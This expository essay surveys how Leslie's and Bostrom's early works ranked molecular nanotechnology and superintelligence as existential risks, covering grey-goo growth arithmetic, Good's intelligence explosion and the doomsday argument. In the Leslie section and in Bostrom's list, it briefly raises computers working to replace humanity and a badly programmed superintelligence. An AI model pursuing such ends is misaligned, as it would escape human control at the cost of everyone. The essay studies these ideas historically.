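# Nanotechnology and superintelligence in early surveys of existential risk, 1996–2008

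## The two technologies and what it means to rank risks

The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Existential Risks* (2002) counted a risk as existential if a bad outcome would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Existential risks are the most severe kind of global catastrophic risk, a wider category that includes anything that could seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. A pandemic that killed fifty million people and then burned out would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one, because humanity would recover.

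Four works set the pattern for cataloguing existential risks. The philosopher John Leslie published *The End of the World* in 1996, and Bostrom's paper followed in 2002. The astrophysicist Martin Rees published *Our Final Century* in 2003, and Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited a volume of essays, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, in 2008. Alongside familiar dangers such as nuclear war, all four works discuss molecular nanotechnology and superintelligent machines, neither of which had been built. The works rank these two technologies differently and were written for different readers.

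| Work | Year | Author's field | Kind of text | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, *The End of the World* | 1996 | Philosophy | Scholarly book | Philosophers and educated general readers |
| Bostrom, *Existential Risks* | 2002 | Philosophy | Journal article | Academics and others interested in future technology |
| Rees, *Our Final Century* | 2003 | Astrophysics | Popular science book | The general public |
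| Bostrom and Ćirković, *Global Catastrophic Risks* | 2008 | Philosophy and astronomy (the editors); many fields (the contributors) | Edited volume, about 25 contributors | General readers, students, academics, policy-makers |

### Molecular nanotechnology

The American engineer Eric Drexler introduced the idea to a wide public in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He began by observing that the same atoms can be soil, air and water in one arrangement and ripe strawberries in another. Human technology has always rearranged atoms, from chipping flint to machining aluminium, but it moves them in enormous numbers at once, with no control over any particular one. Drexler called this bulk technology and contrasted it with a molecular technology that would put individual atoms and molecules where a designer wanted them.

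The device that would do this is the assembler. In ordinary chemistry, reactive molecules drift in a solution and react when they collide. An assembler would instead hold a reactive molecule on the end of a tiny arm and press it against a chosen spot on the object under construction. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, call this mechanosynthesis and say the arm's physical force would supply the energy for reactions that would not otherwise happen. The assembler would follow a stored program, much as a ribosome in a living cell follows the instructions on a strand of RNA to make a protein. Drexler wrote that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist", a qualification that both his critics and his admirers tended to overlook. Scientists have disputed whether such a device could work at all.

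A machine that can build most things can presumably build a copy of itself, and this possibility alarmed people. Drexler estimated how long the copying would take, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle reprint. He added up the parts a self-copying system would need (arms, tape readers, chemical processors, a simple computer) and got a total of fewer than 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to leave a margin. If the system placed a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in a thousand seconds, or about seventeen minutes, which is close to the time a bacterium takes under good conditions.

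The copies then make copies. Starting from one replicator, the number after *t* seconds is 2 raised to the power *t*/1000. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there are about 69 billion replicators. If they consist mostly of carbon, each weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, and together they weigh little more than a milligram. After 66 doublings, a little over eighteen hours, they weigh a tonne and a half. After 105 doublings, at twenty-nine hours, they outweigh all the carbon in living things on Earth, which biologists put at roughly 550 billion tonnes. They reach the mass of the Earth after 138 doublings, or about thirty-eight hours.

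This arithmetic was frightening for two reasons. The danger becomes visible late, because the whole swarm would fit on a fingertip for the first ten hours and it grows twelvefold every hour. The result also barely depends on the exact copying time. Drexler's later technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), gave a more cautious figure for production systems in general, which would double themselves in under ten thousand seconds. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) lists such systems among his proposed applications. At ten thousand seconds per doubling, ten times slower than the replicator in the bottle, the swarm passes the carbon in the biosphere after about twelve days instead of twenty-nine hours.

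The calculation gives a generous upper bound, however, because it assumes that raw material and energy never run short and that waste heat never builds up. Bacteria double about as fast as Drexler's replicator, but they run out of food before they can outweigh the Earth. A colony that spreads from a single point also exhausts the material at its center. After that, only the replicators at the edge can keep copying, and the colony grows much more slowly than it would by repeated doubling.

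To threaten the biosphere, a replicator would therefore have to do more than copy itself. It would also have to feed on ordinary living matter or soil, find its own energy, and survive outdoors with nobody directing it. In his 1986 book, Drexler imagined artificial plants, with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the day, that would crowd out real ones, and omnivorous artificial bacteria that could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People call this scenario, in which runaway self-copying machines consume the biosphere, grey goo. The machines need not be grey or gooey, and Freitas and Merkle think "global ecophagy", the eating of the world's ecosystems, is a more accurate name.

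Grey goo usually means an accidental release of self-replicating machines. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that reviewed the subject in 2015, concluded that someone would have to design such machines deliberately, and was highly uncertain whether anyone could. A laboratory might design them for some purpose and then lose control of them, or a person might release them in order to kill. The surveys of existential risk treat these as different dangers with different remedies.

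Drexler's proposed defence against both was the active shield, a worldwide system of protective nanomachines that would find and destroy hostile replicators, as white blood cells do with bacteria. The shield would have to cover the whole planet and be working before the first dangerous replicator got loose, whereas an attacker would need only one working replicator. Much therefore depends on whether engineers learn to build the shield or the replicator first.

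The meaning of "nanotechnology" has shifted since 1986, which can confuse readers of the older texts. The word now mostly refers to any work on matter at scales between 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), including carbon nanotubes and special-purpose microscopes. Open Philanthropy knew of no argument that nanotechnology in this broad sense could cause a global catastrophe. The arguments concern Drexler's version, also known as molecular manufacturing or atomically precise manufacturing. Drexler later moved away from free-roaming assemblers towards desktop-sized "nanofactories", in which rows of fixed devices would build objects from a data file. He also came to call the idea of building things literally atom by atom a technically inaccurate popularisation.

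### Superintelligence

Superintelligence, the second technology, is the older idea. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965), a British mathematician who had worked as a wartime codebreaker with Alan Turing, considered an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine would be better at it than any human. It could therefore design a machine better than itself, which could do the same again. Good thought the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

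"Unquestionably" is too strong. Much depends on how hard each round of improvement is compared with the one before. Suppose the first redesign takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the last, because a cleverer machine is doing the work. Then the endless series of redesigns fits into four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on), and something like an explosion occurs, provided each round brings a worthwhile gain. If every round takes two years, progress is steady. If the easy improvements go first and each round takes twice as long as the last, progress soon becomes very slow. The argument has a second gap. Whole industries build machines, not single geniuses, and a machine that can outthink any one person might still fall short of thousands of engineers working together, at least until someone could run many copies of it.

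Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so he was not writing to warn people off. He thought the first one would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he declined to guess at the principles of later ones, since machines would be designing them. His most famous sentence calls the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that humanity need ever make. Some sources, including organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, end the sentence there. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* prints a fuller version, which adds the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control, and most later worry about superintelligence concerns that condition.

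Bostrom supplied the term that the later surveys use. *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, his paper from the late 1990s, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom as well as scientific creativity. A chess program or a calculator does not qualify, however much better than people it is at its one task. The definition leaves open what the intellect runs on, so it could also cover an upload (a human mind transferred from a brain to a computer) or a biologically enhanced brain. Drexler also expected thinking machines and gave them a chapter of *Engines of Creation*.

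Neither technology existed when any of the four works appeared. Nobody had built an assembler, let alone one that could copy itself, and no machine came close to meeting Good's definition. Good had thought that one would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. Bostrom's paper argued that one would arrive in the first third of the twenty-first.

This makes the two technologies different from asteroids or epidemics, whose past frequency gives some guide to the future. Any probability for grey goo or a hostile superintelligence can only be somebody's judgement. Bostrom accepted this and held that a risk exists whenever people cannot rule out a bad outcome given what they know. His example was the first atomic bomb test, which some of the scientists involved had worried might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom considered it a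 real existential risk at the time because the people deciding could not be sure. By the same reasoning, a sceptic who thinks assemblers are probably impossible should give grey goo a much lower probability, but not zero without a proof.

### Four meanings of "ranked higher"

If one author ranks nanotechnology above AI and another ranks AI above nanotechnology, they may not disagree, because "above" can mean at least four things.

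Ranking one technology above another can mean that it is more likely to cause human extinction. Bostrom ordered his list of sudden extinction disasters by his own rough estimate of their probability, and offered the order as a basis for discussion. Such an estimate combines the chance that anyone ever builds the technology with the chance that it kills everyone if they do. In an invented example, a technology with a 20 per cent chance of being built and a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction if it is built carries a 2 per cent risk. Another with a 90 per cent chance of being built but only a 1 per cent chance of then causing extinction carries a 0.9 per cent risk. The first ranks higher, even though it will probably never be built. The period matters too, since a risk that is small in this century may be large over the next five.

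Authors who call one danger nearer than another are usually talking about dates. Good and Bostrom, for example, forecast when a superintelligence would arrive, and those forecasts don't imply anything about how likely it is to kill people. A technology expected later may be far more dangerous than one expected soon. Dates still matter to the other rankings, because the technology that arrives first can make the second more or less dangerous, and because an early danger leaves less time to prepare.

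Bostrom measured severity by how many people a disaster would affect and how badly it would affect each of them. The 2008 volume used severity to decide which risks to include. According to a review by Baum (2009), it defined a global catastrophe as an event that causes roughly ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage, or more, however improbable the event may be. Baum also gave the usual definition of risk as probability multiplied by magnitude, so severity is only one of two factors. Two disasters that would each kill everyone are equal in deaths, but Bostrom's definition of existential risk can distinguish between them because it concerns Earth-originating intelligent life and not only human beings. Grey goo would leave no minds, whereas a superintelligence that killed humanity would itself be a mind that originated on Earth. Whether its survival would make the outcome any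 less bad depends on how much one values its existence.

Finally, an author may mean that a danger deserves more attention or money. Bostrom wrote that, other things equal, a risk is more serious if its probability is substantial and "if our actions can make that probability significantly greater or smaller". The second condition can overturn a ranking by likelihood. If nothing anyone does will change a 10 per cent risk, but a research programme could halve a 2 per cent risk, the money should go to the smaller risk. The number of people already working on a problem also matters. In its review, Open Philanthropy considered what a funder could do and who else was doing it separately from how bad the danger was, and it remained highly uncertain whether speeding up work on atomically precise manufacturing would do more good than harm.

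The two famous arguments for alarm bear on only some of the ways to rank these risks. Drexler's doubling calculation concerns how fast and how bad a disaster with replicators could be. It gives no reason to think that anyone will build a replicator, or do so soon. Good's argument likewise describes what follows once an ultraintelligent machine exists, so his forecast of its date needed separate grounds. A writer could accept both arguments, expect superintelligence to come first, think replicators more likely to kill everyone, and still have to decide which deserves the next research grant.

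## John Leslie, 1996: computers as the nearer danger, grey goo centuries away

Leslie taught at the University of Guelph in Canada and also wrote about cosmology. A month before *The End of the World* came out, he summarised its case in *The end is nigh* (Leslie, 1996), an article in a newspaper for British academics. He gave humanity little more than an even chance of surviving the next five hundred years.

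The book has two chapters on dangers, and Ronald Bracewell, an electrical engineer at Stanford, reproduced the full list in his Times Higher Education review, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996). Leslie began with seven risks that people already recognised, including nuclear war, biological warfare, the loss of the ozone layer and disease. He then divided the risks that people often overlook into natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts, and man-made ones. Nanotechnology is third among the man-made disasters and computers are fourth. They follow an unwillingness to rear children and disasters from genetic engineering, and precede stranger possibilities, such as physicists setting off a new big bang in a laboratory. A last group covers risks from philosophy.

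Leslie sorted the dangers by kind, so although childlessness comes before both technologies in the numbering, this does not rank it as a greater threat. The list gives no dates or probabilities. In the newspaper article, he wrote that "one would probably need to wait another two or three centuries" for grey goo, and that full-sized computers, not highly miniaturised ones, pose the main threat in the near future.

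Leslie had just explained that nanomachines could copy themselves because they would carry tiny computers, so he was comparing small computers with large ones. He did not claim that computers were a greater threat than nuclear war or germ weapons. He clearly thought computers would become dangerous sooner than grey goo, but he did not say which of the two would be likelier to kill everyone if it came.

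Leslie also gave no separate probability for either danger. His starting estimate for all dangers together was a 5 per cent chance of extinction within five centuries, which he called a "guesstimate", though not one pulled out of thin air. He declined to combine the separate risks mathematically, on the grounds that the total could not exceed 100 per cent. Bracewell objected that actuaries combine such risks all the time. If the yearly risk is constant, 5 per cent over five centuries comes to about one chance in 10,000 each year. A proper calculation would have needed a figure like that for every danger on the list.

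### Three routes from computers to disaster

Leslie described three ways in which computers might bring disaster, and they have little in common apart from the computers.

Leslie wrote that computers already helped to control nuclear weapons, to a degree that the authorities kept secret. This danger needed no advance in technology. John Allemang, who reviewed the book for the Canadian trade magazine *Quill and Quire* (1996), found its information on false alarms in military detection systems detailed and up to date. But a nuclear war started by a computer fault would kill people in the same way as one started on purpose, so counting it under computers makes that entry look larger without adding a new way for humanity to die.

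Societies also increasingly depended on computerised information systems, which might break down catastrophically. The philosopher Quentin Smith criticised the book at length in *John Leslie, The End Of The World* (Smith 1998), which includes a reply from Leslie on this subject. Leslie cited press forecasts about the millennium bug, a fault in software that stored years as two digits. The most extreme forecast was that 45,000 mainframe computers would crash and paralyse whole societies, and the US Defense Department had warned that some weapon systems could run out of control. Nothing of the kind happened in 2000, partly because companies and governments spent heavily on repairs. Even the worst forecast described paralysis, which is several steps short of human extinction.

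Only the replacement of humans by machines depends on artificial intelligence. Leslie reported that people working in the field often expected computers to overtake humans during the coming century. Several suggested that it might be good if computers then replaced all of us, since computers could be happier and longer-lived as well as smarter. At least one expert, whom he did not name, had announced that he was working towards this. Leslie added that the computers might soon be working towards it themselves, but did not explain how. He described nothing like Good's intelligence explosion in the article, and emphasized what people might choose.

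Of the dangers from computers, Leslie seems to have become most concerned about their replacing humans. His later summary of the threats in *Risking human extinction* (Leslie, 1999) includes disasters from nanotechnology and the complete replacement of humans by computers, "as some people think would be desirable", but not computer breakdown or computer control of weapons. This is only weak evidence of a change of mind, because a summary has to leave things out.

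### Bad philosophy

Unlike most of the dangers on the list, replacement by machines was something some people wanted, and Leslie thought "bad philosophy" might be part of the reason.

One of the two mistakes Leslie had in mind was assuming that a sufficiently clever computer would have a life worth living. He found it far from clear that computers, however smart, would ever be truly conscious. If they are not, people who handed the world over to them would have given up billions of lives and left nobody to enjoy anything. For Leslie, then, surviving machines could make human extinction less bad only if they were conscious.

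The other mistake was in ethics. Leslie wrote that numerous philosophers now regarded ethics as just a way of reducing conflicts between whatever people exist. On that view, nobody has a right to be born, so nobody is wronged if the human race stops. He argued the opposite in a chapter of *The End of the World* titled "Why prolong human history?" He also listed negative utilitarianism among the risks from philosophy. This doctrine holds that we should aim only to reduce suffering, and an empty planet would have none.

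Each mistake removes a reason to stop. Researchers who believe the machines will be happy see a gain in replacing humans, and those who believe that extinction wrongs nobody see no loss to set against it. Leslie did not need to prove that computers could never be conscious, because replacement would be irreversible and serious doubt is reason enough to avoid it. How much these views raised the probability of disaster is a separate question. Leslie offered no evidence that such views had changed what laboratories built, and he joked that the doctrines were a threat to survival only "assuming that anyone listened to philosophers".

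### The doomsday argument in his own figures

In the article, Leslie raised his estimate of the risk of extinction within five centuries from 5 to 40 per cent because of the doomsday argument. The cosmologist Brandon Carter had thought of the argument in the early 1980s but kept fairly quiet about it. The astrophysicist Richard Gott later found a version independently, and Leslie became the argument's most prolific defender.

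The reasoning is easiest to follow in one of Leslie's lotteries, which John Reilly (1998) retold in his review *The Long View*. You have a ticket in a draw, and you think it 98 per cent likely that a thousand people entered and 2 per cent likely that only ten did. Then your ticket comes out among the first three. The chance of that is three in ten if there were ten tickets, but three in a thousand if there were a thousand, so your early draw is a hundred times more likely in the small lottery. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, raises the probability of the small lottery from 2 per cent to 67 per cent.

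When the lottery is applied to the human race, the number of people who will ever live corresponds to the number of tickets, and a person's place in the order of births corresponds to the draw. About 60 billion people had been born by the 1990s, and 5.7 billion of them, roughly one in ten, were alive. If humanity dies out soon, people alive today are in an ordinary position, because about a tenth of all humans share it. If humanity lasts, perhaps by colonising the galaxy, today's people might be one in 10,000 of all who ever live.

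Leslie's article has these figures but not the sum, which goes as follows:

- Extinction soon: 0.05 × 1/10 = 0.005
- Extinction much later: 0.95 × 1/10,000 = 0.000095
- Revised probability of extinction soon: 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.000095) ≈ 0.98

So a 5 per cent risk becomes a 98 per cent risk. Bostrom got the same result when he explained Leslie's version in *The Doomsday Argument* (2002), a chapter of his book on this kind of reasoning. He compared a total of 200 billion humans with a total of 200 trillion, again a thousandfold difference.

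The jump is larger when one compares early extinction with a larger future. At the 1990s rate of about 130 million births a year, it would take some 440,000 years before today's people were only one in 10,000.

| The alternative to early extinction | Today's people as a share of all humans | Risk of early extinction, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 more years at the 1990s birth rate | about 1 in 240 | 56% |
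| 440,000 more years at that rate | 1 in 10,000 | 98% |
| Colonising the galaxy | 1 in 10 million | over 99.99% |

### Why he stopped at 40 per cent, or 30

Leslie's own figures therefore lead to 98 per cent, but his published estimate was 40 per cent. The article does not explain the difference. Leslie told Smith in private correspondence that he had lowered his estimate because he believed the universe may well be significantly indeterministic, meaning that the present does not fix the future.

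Suppose instead that the organiser has sold ten tickets, you hold number 7, and tomorrow she will toss a coin to decide whether to sell 990 more. Your low number is not evidence about the coin, because you would hold it whichever way the coin fell, and there is not yet any fact about how many tickets there will be. If human survival depends on events that are undecided in this way, an early position in history is not evidence about them. If the future is already settled, the original lottery is the better comparison and the full shift applies. Leslie thought the truth lay somewhere in between, so he accepted part of the shift.

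He did not say how he chose the size of that part. A crude reconstruction is a weighted average of the two cases, which comes to 40 per cent if the full argument gets a weight of about three-eighths and the rest stays at 5 per cent.

The book gives a different figure. Bracewell quoted Leslie as feeling inclined to say that the probability of surviving five centuries was "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 per cent", which leaves a 30 per cent risk. Later writers usually repeat the 30 per cent figure, including Bostrom (2009), who noted that it rests partly on the doomsday argument. Smith's correspondence confirms that this figure includes the argument and that the estimate without it was 5 per cent. Leslie seems to have held both published figures loosely, since they appeared a month apart and one is a third larger than the other. By 1999 he said only that humans may well have a good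 chance of surviving the next five centuries.

### Objections

Reviewers disagreed about the argument. According to Smith, Antony Flew thought it "manifestly valid". Tännsjö (1997), in *Doom soon?*, sympathised with the book's main thrust but found this part unconvincing.

Most people's first objection is that an ancient Roman could have reasoned the same way and been wrong. Leslie's answer, as Reilly reported it, was that the Roman was in an unlikely position because he lived early, and somebody has to live early. Good reasoning from probabilities misleads the few people in unusual positions and serves everybody else. Leslie also thought that the population explosion had changed the odds, since no earlier generation had made up so large a share of all the humans born up to its time. This reply seems fair, but it shows only that one failure doesn't refute the method, not that the method suits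 the problem.

A deeper objection is to the comparison with a lottery draw. Before you look at your ticket, you know how the lottery works but not which number you hold. Nobody has ever been in that position about their own birth. Bostrom tried to imagine a case in which a person knows everything relevant about the risks to humanity but not his own place in the sequence of births. He found a flaw in the best candidate and concluded that a sceptic could reasonably reject the comparison until somebody found a better case.

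Other critics accept the draw but also count your existence as evidence. If a thousand times more people will live in the long future than in the short one, then perhaps you were a thousand times more likely to be born in it. With Leslie's figures, the odds against early extinction start at 19 to 1. Your existence raises them to 19,000 to 1, and your early position brings them back to 19 to 1, a risk of exactly 5 per cent. Olum (2002) defended this view in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, and Bostrom's annotated *Preprint archive* traces it to Dennis Dieks in 1992.

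One way to avoid the doomsday argument is to treat your own existence as evidence for a large population. But a philosopher who did this could be almost certain, without any experiment, that of two equally supported theories of the universe, the one with a trillion times more inhabitants is true. Olum accepted this consequence, while Bostrom and Ćirković thought it absurd and wrote a reply to him. Bostrom nonetheless rejected the doomsday argument on other grounds in his survey. Earlier, in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, he had listed the evidence of one's own existence among the main problems still to settle, and thought that Leslie had satisfactorily answered the many other objections.

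Leslie was more cautious in *The Risk that Humans Will Soon Be Extinct*, published after the 2008 volume. He conceded that how to apply the principle was controversial, but still thought it safe to conclude that humanity's chances of colonising the galaxy cannot be high.

### What the argument does to the ranking

If the doomsday argument works, it raises the probability of every cause of early extinction, because it concerns how many people will ever live, not what kills them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nuclear war made up 2 points of Leslie's original 5 per cent, computers 1 point and grey goo half a point. Raising the total to 40 per cent would then raise them to about 16, 8 and 4 points. All three would look far more alarming, but their order would be the same.

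The doomsday argument slightly favours whichever disaster comes first. Suppose computers would end humanity in a hundred years, and grey goo in two hundred and fifty. At the 1990s birth rate, about 73 billion people will ever have lived in the first case and about 93 billion in the second. The argument therefore favours the computer disaster over grey goo by a factor of about 1.3, while it favours both over the 440,000-year future by a factor of more than six hundred. Leslie's view that computers were the nearer danger came from his sense of how fast the two technologies were moving, and owes almost nothing to the doomsday argument.

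Replacement by machines is harder to classify in the doomsday argument, because the result depends on whether intelligent machines belong to the reference class, the beings among whom you treat yourself as a random member. If they do, a future in which trillions of them replace us counts as a long future, and your being human is evidence against it. In an email discussion of the book, *Re: Leslie's "The End of the World"*, Bostrom (1998) wrote that if machine and biological minds belong to the same class, finding yourself biological indicates that machines will not vastly outnumber humans. A year earlier, in *The Doomsday argument*, Bostrom (1997) had warned a mailing list of transhumanists, who hope that technology will carry people beyond human limits, that the argument could refute the core of their world-view.

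If the class includes only humans, replacement ends it early, and the argument makes that outcome several hundred times more probable relative to a long human future. The choice of class affects this result more than any date or prior probability Leslie supplied.

Leslie did not think that the choice mattered much. Bostrom quoted his reason from the book, that over the next few centuries there would presumably be little chance of transferring human thought to machines in a way that would lead people to call them human. Bostrom answered that many people who had studied the question expected such machines within fifty years. Leslie's article reported that AI researchers expected computers to overtake us within a century. Leslie's two statements are compatible if a computer can surpass people in intelligence without anybody regarding it as human, which a writer who doubted that computers would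 be conscious could well believe.

His other answer was that people may choose the class to suit their question. Someone interested in the future of two-armed humans can count only those, and someone else can include three-armed descendants with godlike intelligence. But with the narrower class, the argument implies only that there will soon be no more two-armed humans, which could happen either because everyone dies or because their descendants grow a third arm.

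Leslie could have used his doubt about machine consciousness to exclude machines from the class, since a machine with no experiences cannot find itself anywhere in history. He does not seem to have done so. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that, as far as he knew, Leslie had never considered excluding machine minds because they were too different from ours. Leslie saw replacement by machines as a tragedy because they might not be conscious. If he had also excluded them from the class for that reason, replacement would have become one of the likelier ways for the human race to end.

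## Nick Bostrom, 2002: nanotechnology first on the list, superintelligence fourth

Bostrom was in the philosophy department at Yale when the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published his paper in March 2002. He had given an early version as a talk at the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a note to the institute's readers, he mentioned that he had given "particular attention" to the destructive uses of nanotechnology. Leslie had sorted dangers by kind, but Bostrom tried to rank them by probability, and he put nanotechnology first.

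When Bostrom announced a draft in May 2001, its abstract named only nanotechnology and machine intelligence. He added nuclear holocaust to the abstract before publication, and the text has changed little since. In the copy now on his website, he has corrected typing errors, given his affiliation as Oxford, repaired references and, in a footnote, raised the yield of the Hiroshima bomb from 2 kilotons to about 16. The rankings, the estimate of total risk and the policy advice are unchanged, so the online copy gives his views as of 2002. He later ranked the dangers differently.

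### What makes a risk existential

Bostrom described the size of a risk by its scope, intensity and probability. Scope can be personal, local or global, and intensity can be endurable or terminal, which gives six kinds of risk. Among personal risks, a stolen car is endurable and a fatal crash is terminal. Among local risks, a recession in one country is endurable and genocide is terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable, while existential risks are global and terminal.

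"Terminal" covers death and also fates such as a life sentence or permanent enslavement, which victims survive but which keep them from ever living the sort of life they aspire to. The second half of the definition therefore includes disasters that permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential, even if nobody dies.

A conventional world war would fall below this threshold, and so would a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, because humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom wrote that even the worst disasters in history were, for humankind as a whole, "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, attacks this phrase as callous and objects that no event in recorded history could meet the definition. The chapter's more interesting objection is that people who commit genocide try to remake humanity permanently,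 which sounds much like curtailing humanity's potential.

Bostrom could answer part of this, since he wrote that an endurable risk may still be unacceptable and very serious, and his list of existential disasters includes a repressive regime that rules the world for ever. A genocide that stayed local would still fall outside the category, however many people it killed. The high threshold also favours technologies that nobody has built over dangers that have already killed millions in the ranking, because humanity has so far always recovered from epidemics and wars.

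### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom took the names of his four classes partly from T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men" and partly from the title of a book on general relativity. Three of the definitions use the word "posthumanity", by which he meant a society of technologically enhanced people with much longer lives and much greater mental and physical abilities.

| Class | What happens | An example from the paper | How probable Bostrom thought it |
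|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | Earth-originating intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, by accident or on purpose | Someone releases destructive replicators | Much more probable than a crunch |
| Crunch | Human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity | Civilisation collapses and cannot rebuild because the easy coal and oil have gone | Much less probable than a bang |
| Shriek | Some form of posthumanity arises, but only a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable | One upload becomes far cleverer than everybody else and imposes its preferences | Substantial |
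| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything we value | Competition eliminates those who spend resources on play and other unproductive activities | Significant |

Bostrom's classes depend on a view of humanity's potential. If people lived happily for a billion years with the technology of 2002, he would have called the result a crunch, and his examples of crunches include "technological arrest". *Endgame Philosophy* objects that this classification turns a posthuman future from a possibility into an obligation. Someone who does not share Bostrom's view can still accept most of his list of bangs, since almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad.

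Bostrom wrote that without technology our chances of avoiding existential disaster would be nil, because never developing it would itself be a disaster. He therefore did not consider giving up nanotechnology and superintelligence for good a safe option. He asked how carefully people should develop them, and in what order.

### The ranked list

These are the bangs in Bostrom's order:

1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
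2. Nuclear holocaust
3. We are living in a simulation and it gets shut down
4. Badly programmed superintelligence
5. Genetically engineered biological agent
6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology (grey goo)
7. Something unforeseen
8. Physics disasters
9. Naturally occurring disease
10. Asteroid or comet impact
11. Runaway global warming

The order was rough, and Bostrom offered it to start a discussion, not to make "any firm assertions". It implies that he thought nanotechnological attack more likely than superintelligence to cause human extinction, but he gave no probabilities, so he could have thought it slightly more likely or ten times more likely.

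The order also depends on how Bostrom divided the entries. The first covers both a terrorist releasing replicators and a war between states armed with nanotechnology, which have little in common except the technology. If he had listed them separately, either might have ranked below nuclear war. But accidents with nanotechnology have their own entry, so the technology's total risk is larger than its first place suggests.

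The third entry, that we may be living in a simulation that somebody could shut down, looks odd beside nuclear war. Bostrom reasoned that future civilisations might have enough computing power to run a great many detailed simulations of people like us. In that case, most minds like ours would be simulated, and we should take seriously the possibility that ours are too. He knew that some readers would find the entry frivolous, but thought it would be dishonest to leave it out unless somebody refuted the argument.

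Bostrom left out supervolcanoes, gamma-ray bursts and supernovae because he thought them too unlikely to destroy humanity. He also left out a gradual loss of fertility, although Leslie's list of man-made disasters had begun with an unwillingness to rear children. The natural dangers he included are all in roughly the bottom three places, below a catch-all for things nobody has thought of. He argued that humans have survived such hazards for hundreds of thousands of years but have no such record with new technologies. But he acknowledged that if natural disasters wiped out life on most planets like ours, the survivors would still look back on a long and lucky history, so our own past is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

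Bostrom gave only one figure, for the combined probability of existential disasters of every class. He thought it misguided to set this below 25 per cent, and said that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He called this a subjective opinion and did not derive it from the list. He described a direct method of estimating our chances, which is to assign a probability to each disaster, add them up to get the total risk, and subtract that from one to get the probability of success, but he did not carry it out. The method works if each figure is the chance that the disaster in question is the one that actually ends our prospects. Leslie had worried that separate risks might add up to more than 100 per cent, which cannot happen with figures of this kind.

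His other support came from indirect arguments, which he thought added important constraints when taken together. One starts from the fact that we see no sign of aliens, which implies that some step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation spread across the stars is extremely improbable. The step could be ahead of us, which would be bad news, but Bostrom thought what we know of evolution was consistent with its being behind us, so we could not learn much from this argument. He rejected the doomsday argument, which had accounted for most of Leslie's estimate, because he thought our situation did not meet its conditions. He thought the simulation argument gave grounds for pessimism about our prospects, and said he had no room to explain how everything fitted together. The 25 per cent is best read as a considered guess by someone who had thought about the subject for longer than most.

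Bostrom's guess also differs from Leslie's in having no time limit and in including futures in which people survive but lose most of what they could have achieved. Bostrom (2006), in *Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?*, nevertheless put the figure next to Leslie's 30 per cent, and noted that people who think the risk is large may be more likely to publish books about it.

### Why nanotechnology came first

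Bostrom's argument about nanotechnology starts with its mature form, which could produce bacteria-sized robots that copy themselves and feed on dirt or other organic matter. These robots could destroy the biosphere by eating it, poisoning it, burning it or blocking out sunlight. The danger therefore does not depend on the replicators doubling until they have consumed everything, as in Drexler's calculation. A single malicious person with access to the technology might be able to cause this destruction.

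Bostrom then argued that the attack would probably be available before the defence, Drexler's active shield. He said only that the destructive robot "seems considerably easier" to develop, and later listed how much harder the shield would be among the questions that a proper estimate would have to answer. This difference matters because it affects how long we would be exposed, which he called a period of vulnerability.

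During that period somebody would have to keep the technology out of the wrong hands, which might be very hard. Nuclear weapons require rare isotopes and large plants, which inspectors can look for, but nanotechnology would require neither. Partial success would also be of little use. A ban on chemicals that destroy ozone still mostly works if a few factories ignore it, but a single release of robots that can reproduce in the wild could be terminal.

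The danger would continue even if the shield came first, because states could still fight each other with nanotechnological weapons. Bostrom relied on a paper about nanotechnology and international security in which Mark Gubrud argued that such weapons would be more destabilizing than nuclear ones. They would create arms race instability, meaning that each side does best by building more weapons whatever the other side does, and crisis instability, meaning that each side does best by striking first. Two evenly matched rivals would build up their forces until a crisis started a war. Predicting this might not prevent it, since the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union was predicted and still happened.

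All of these steps concern what would happen once the technology existed, not whether anybody can build a replicator that lives on dirt. Bostrom wrote that mature nanotechnology "will enable" such a replicator, but he did not discuss the doubts. Nuclear war needs no new invention, so ranking nanotechnology above it requires a fairly confident forecast. If, to use invented numbers, nuclear war had a 2 per cent chance of causing extinction and mature nanotechnology would have a 20 per cent chance once built, nanotechnology would belong in first place only if the chance of somebody building it were above 10 per cent. A sceptic could therefore accept everything Bostrom wrote about offence, defence and arms races and still rank nanotechnology lower.

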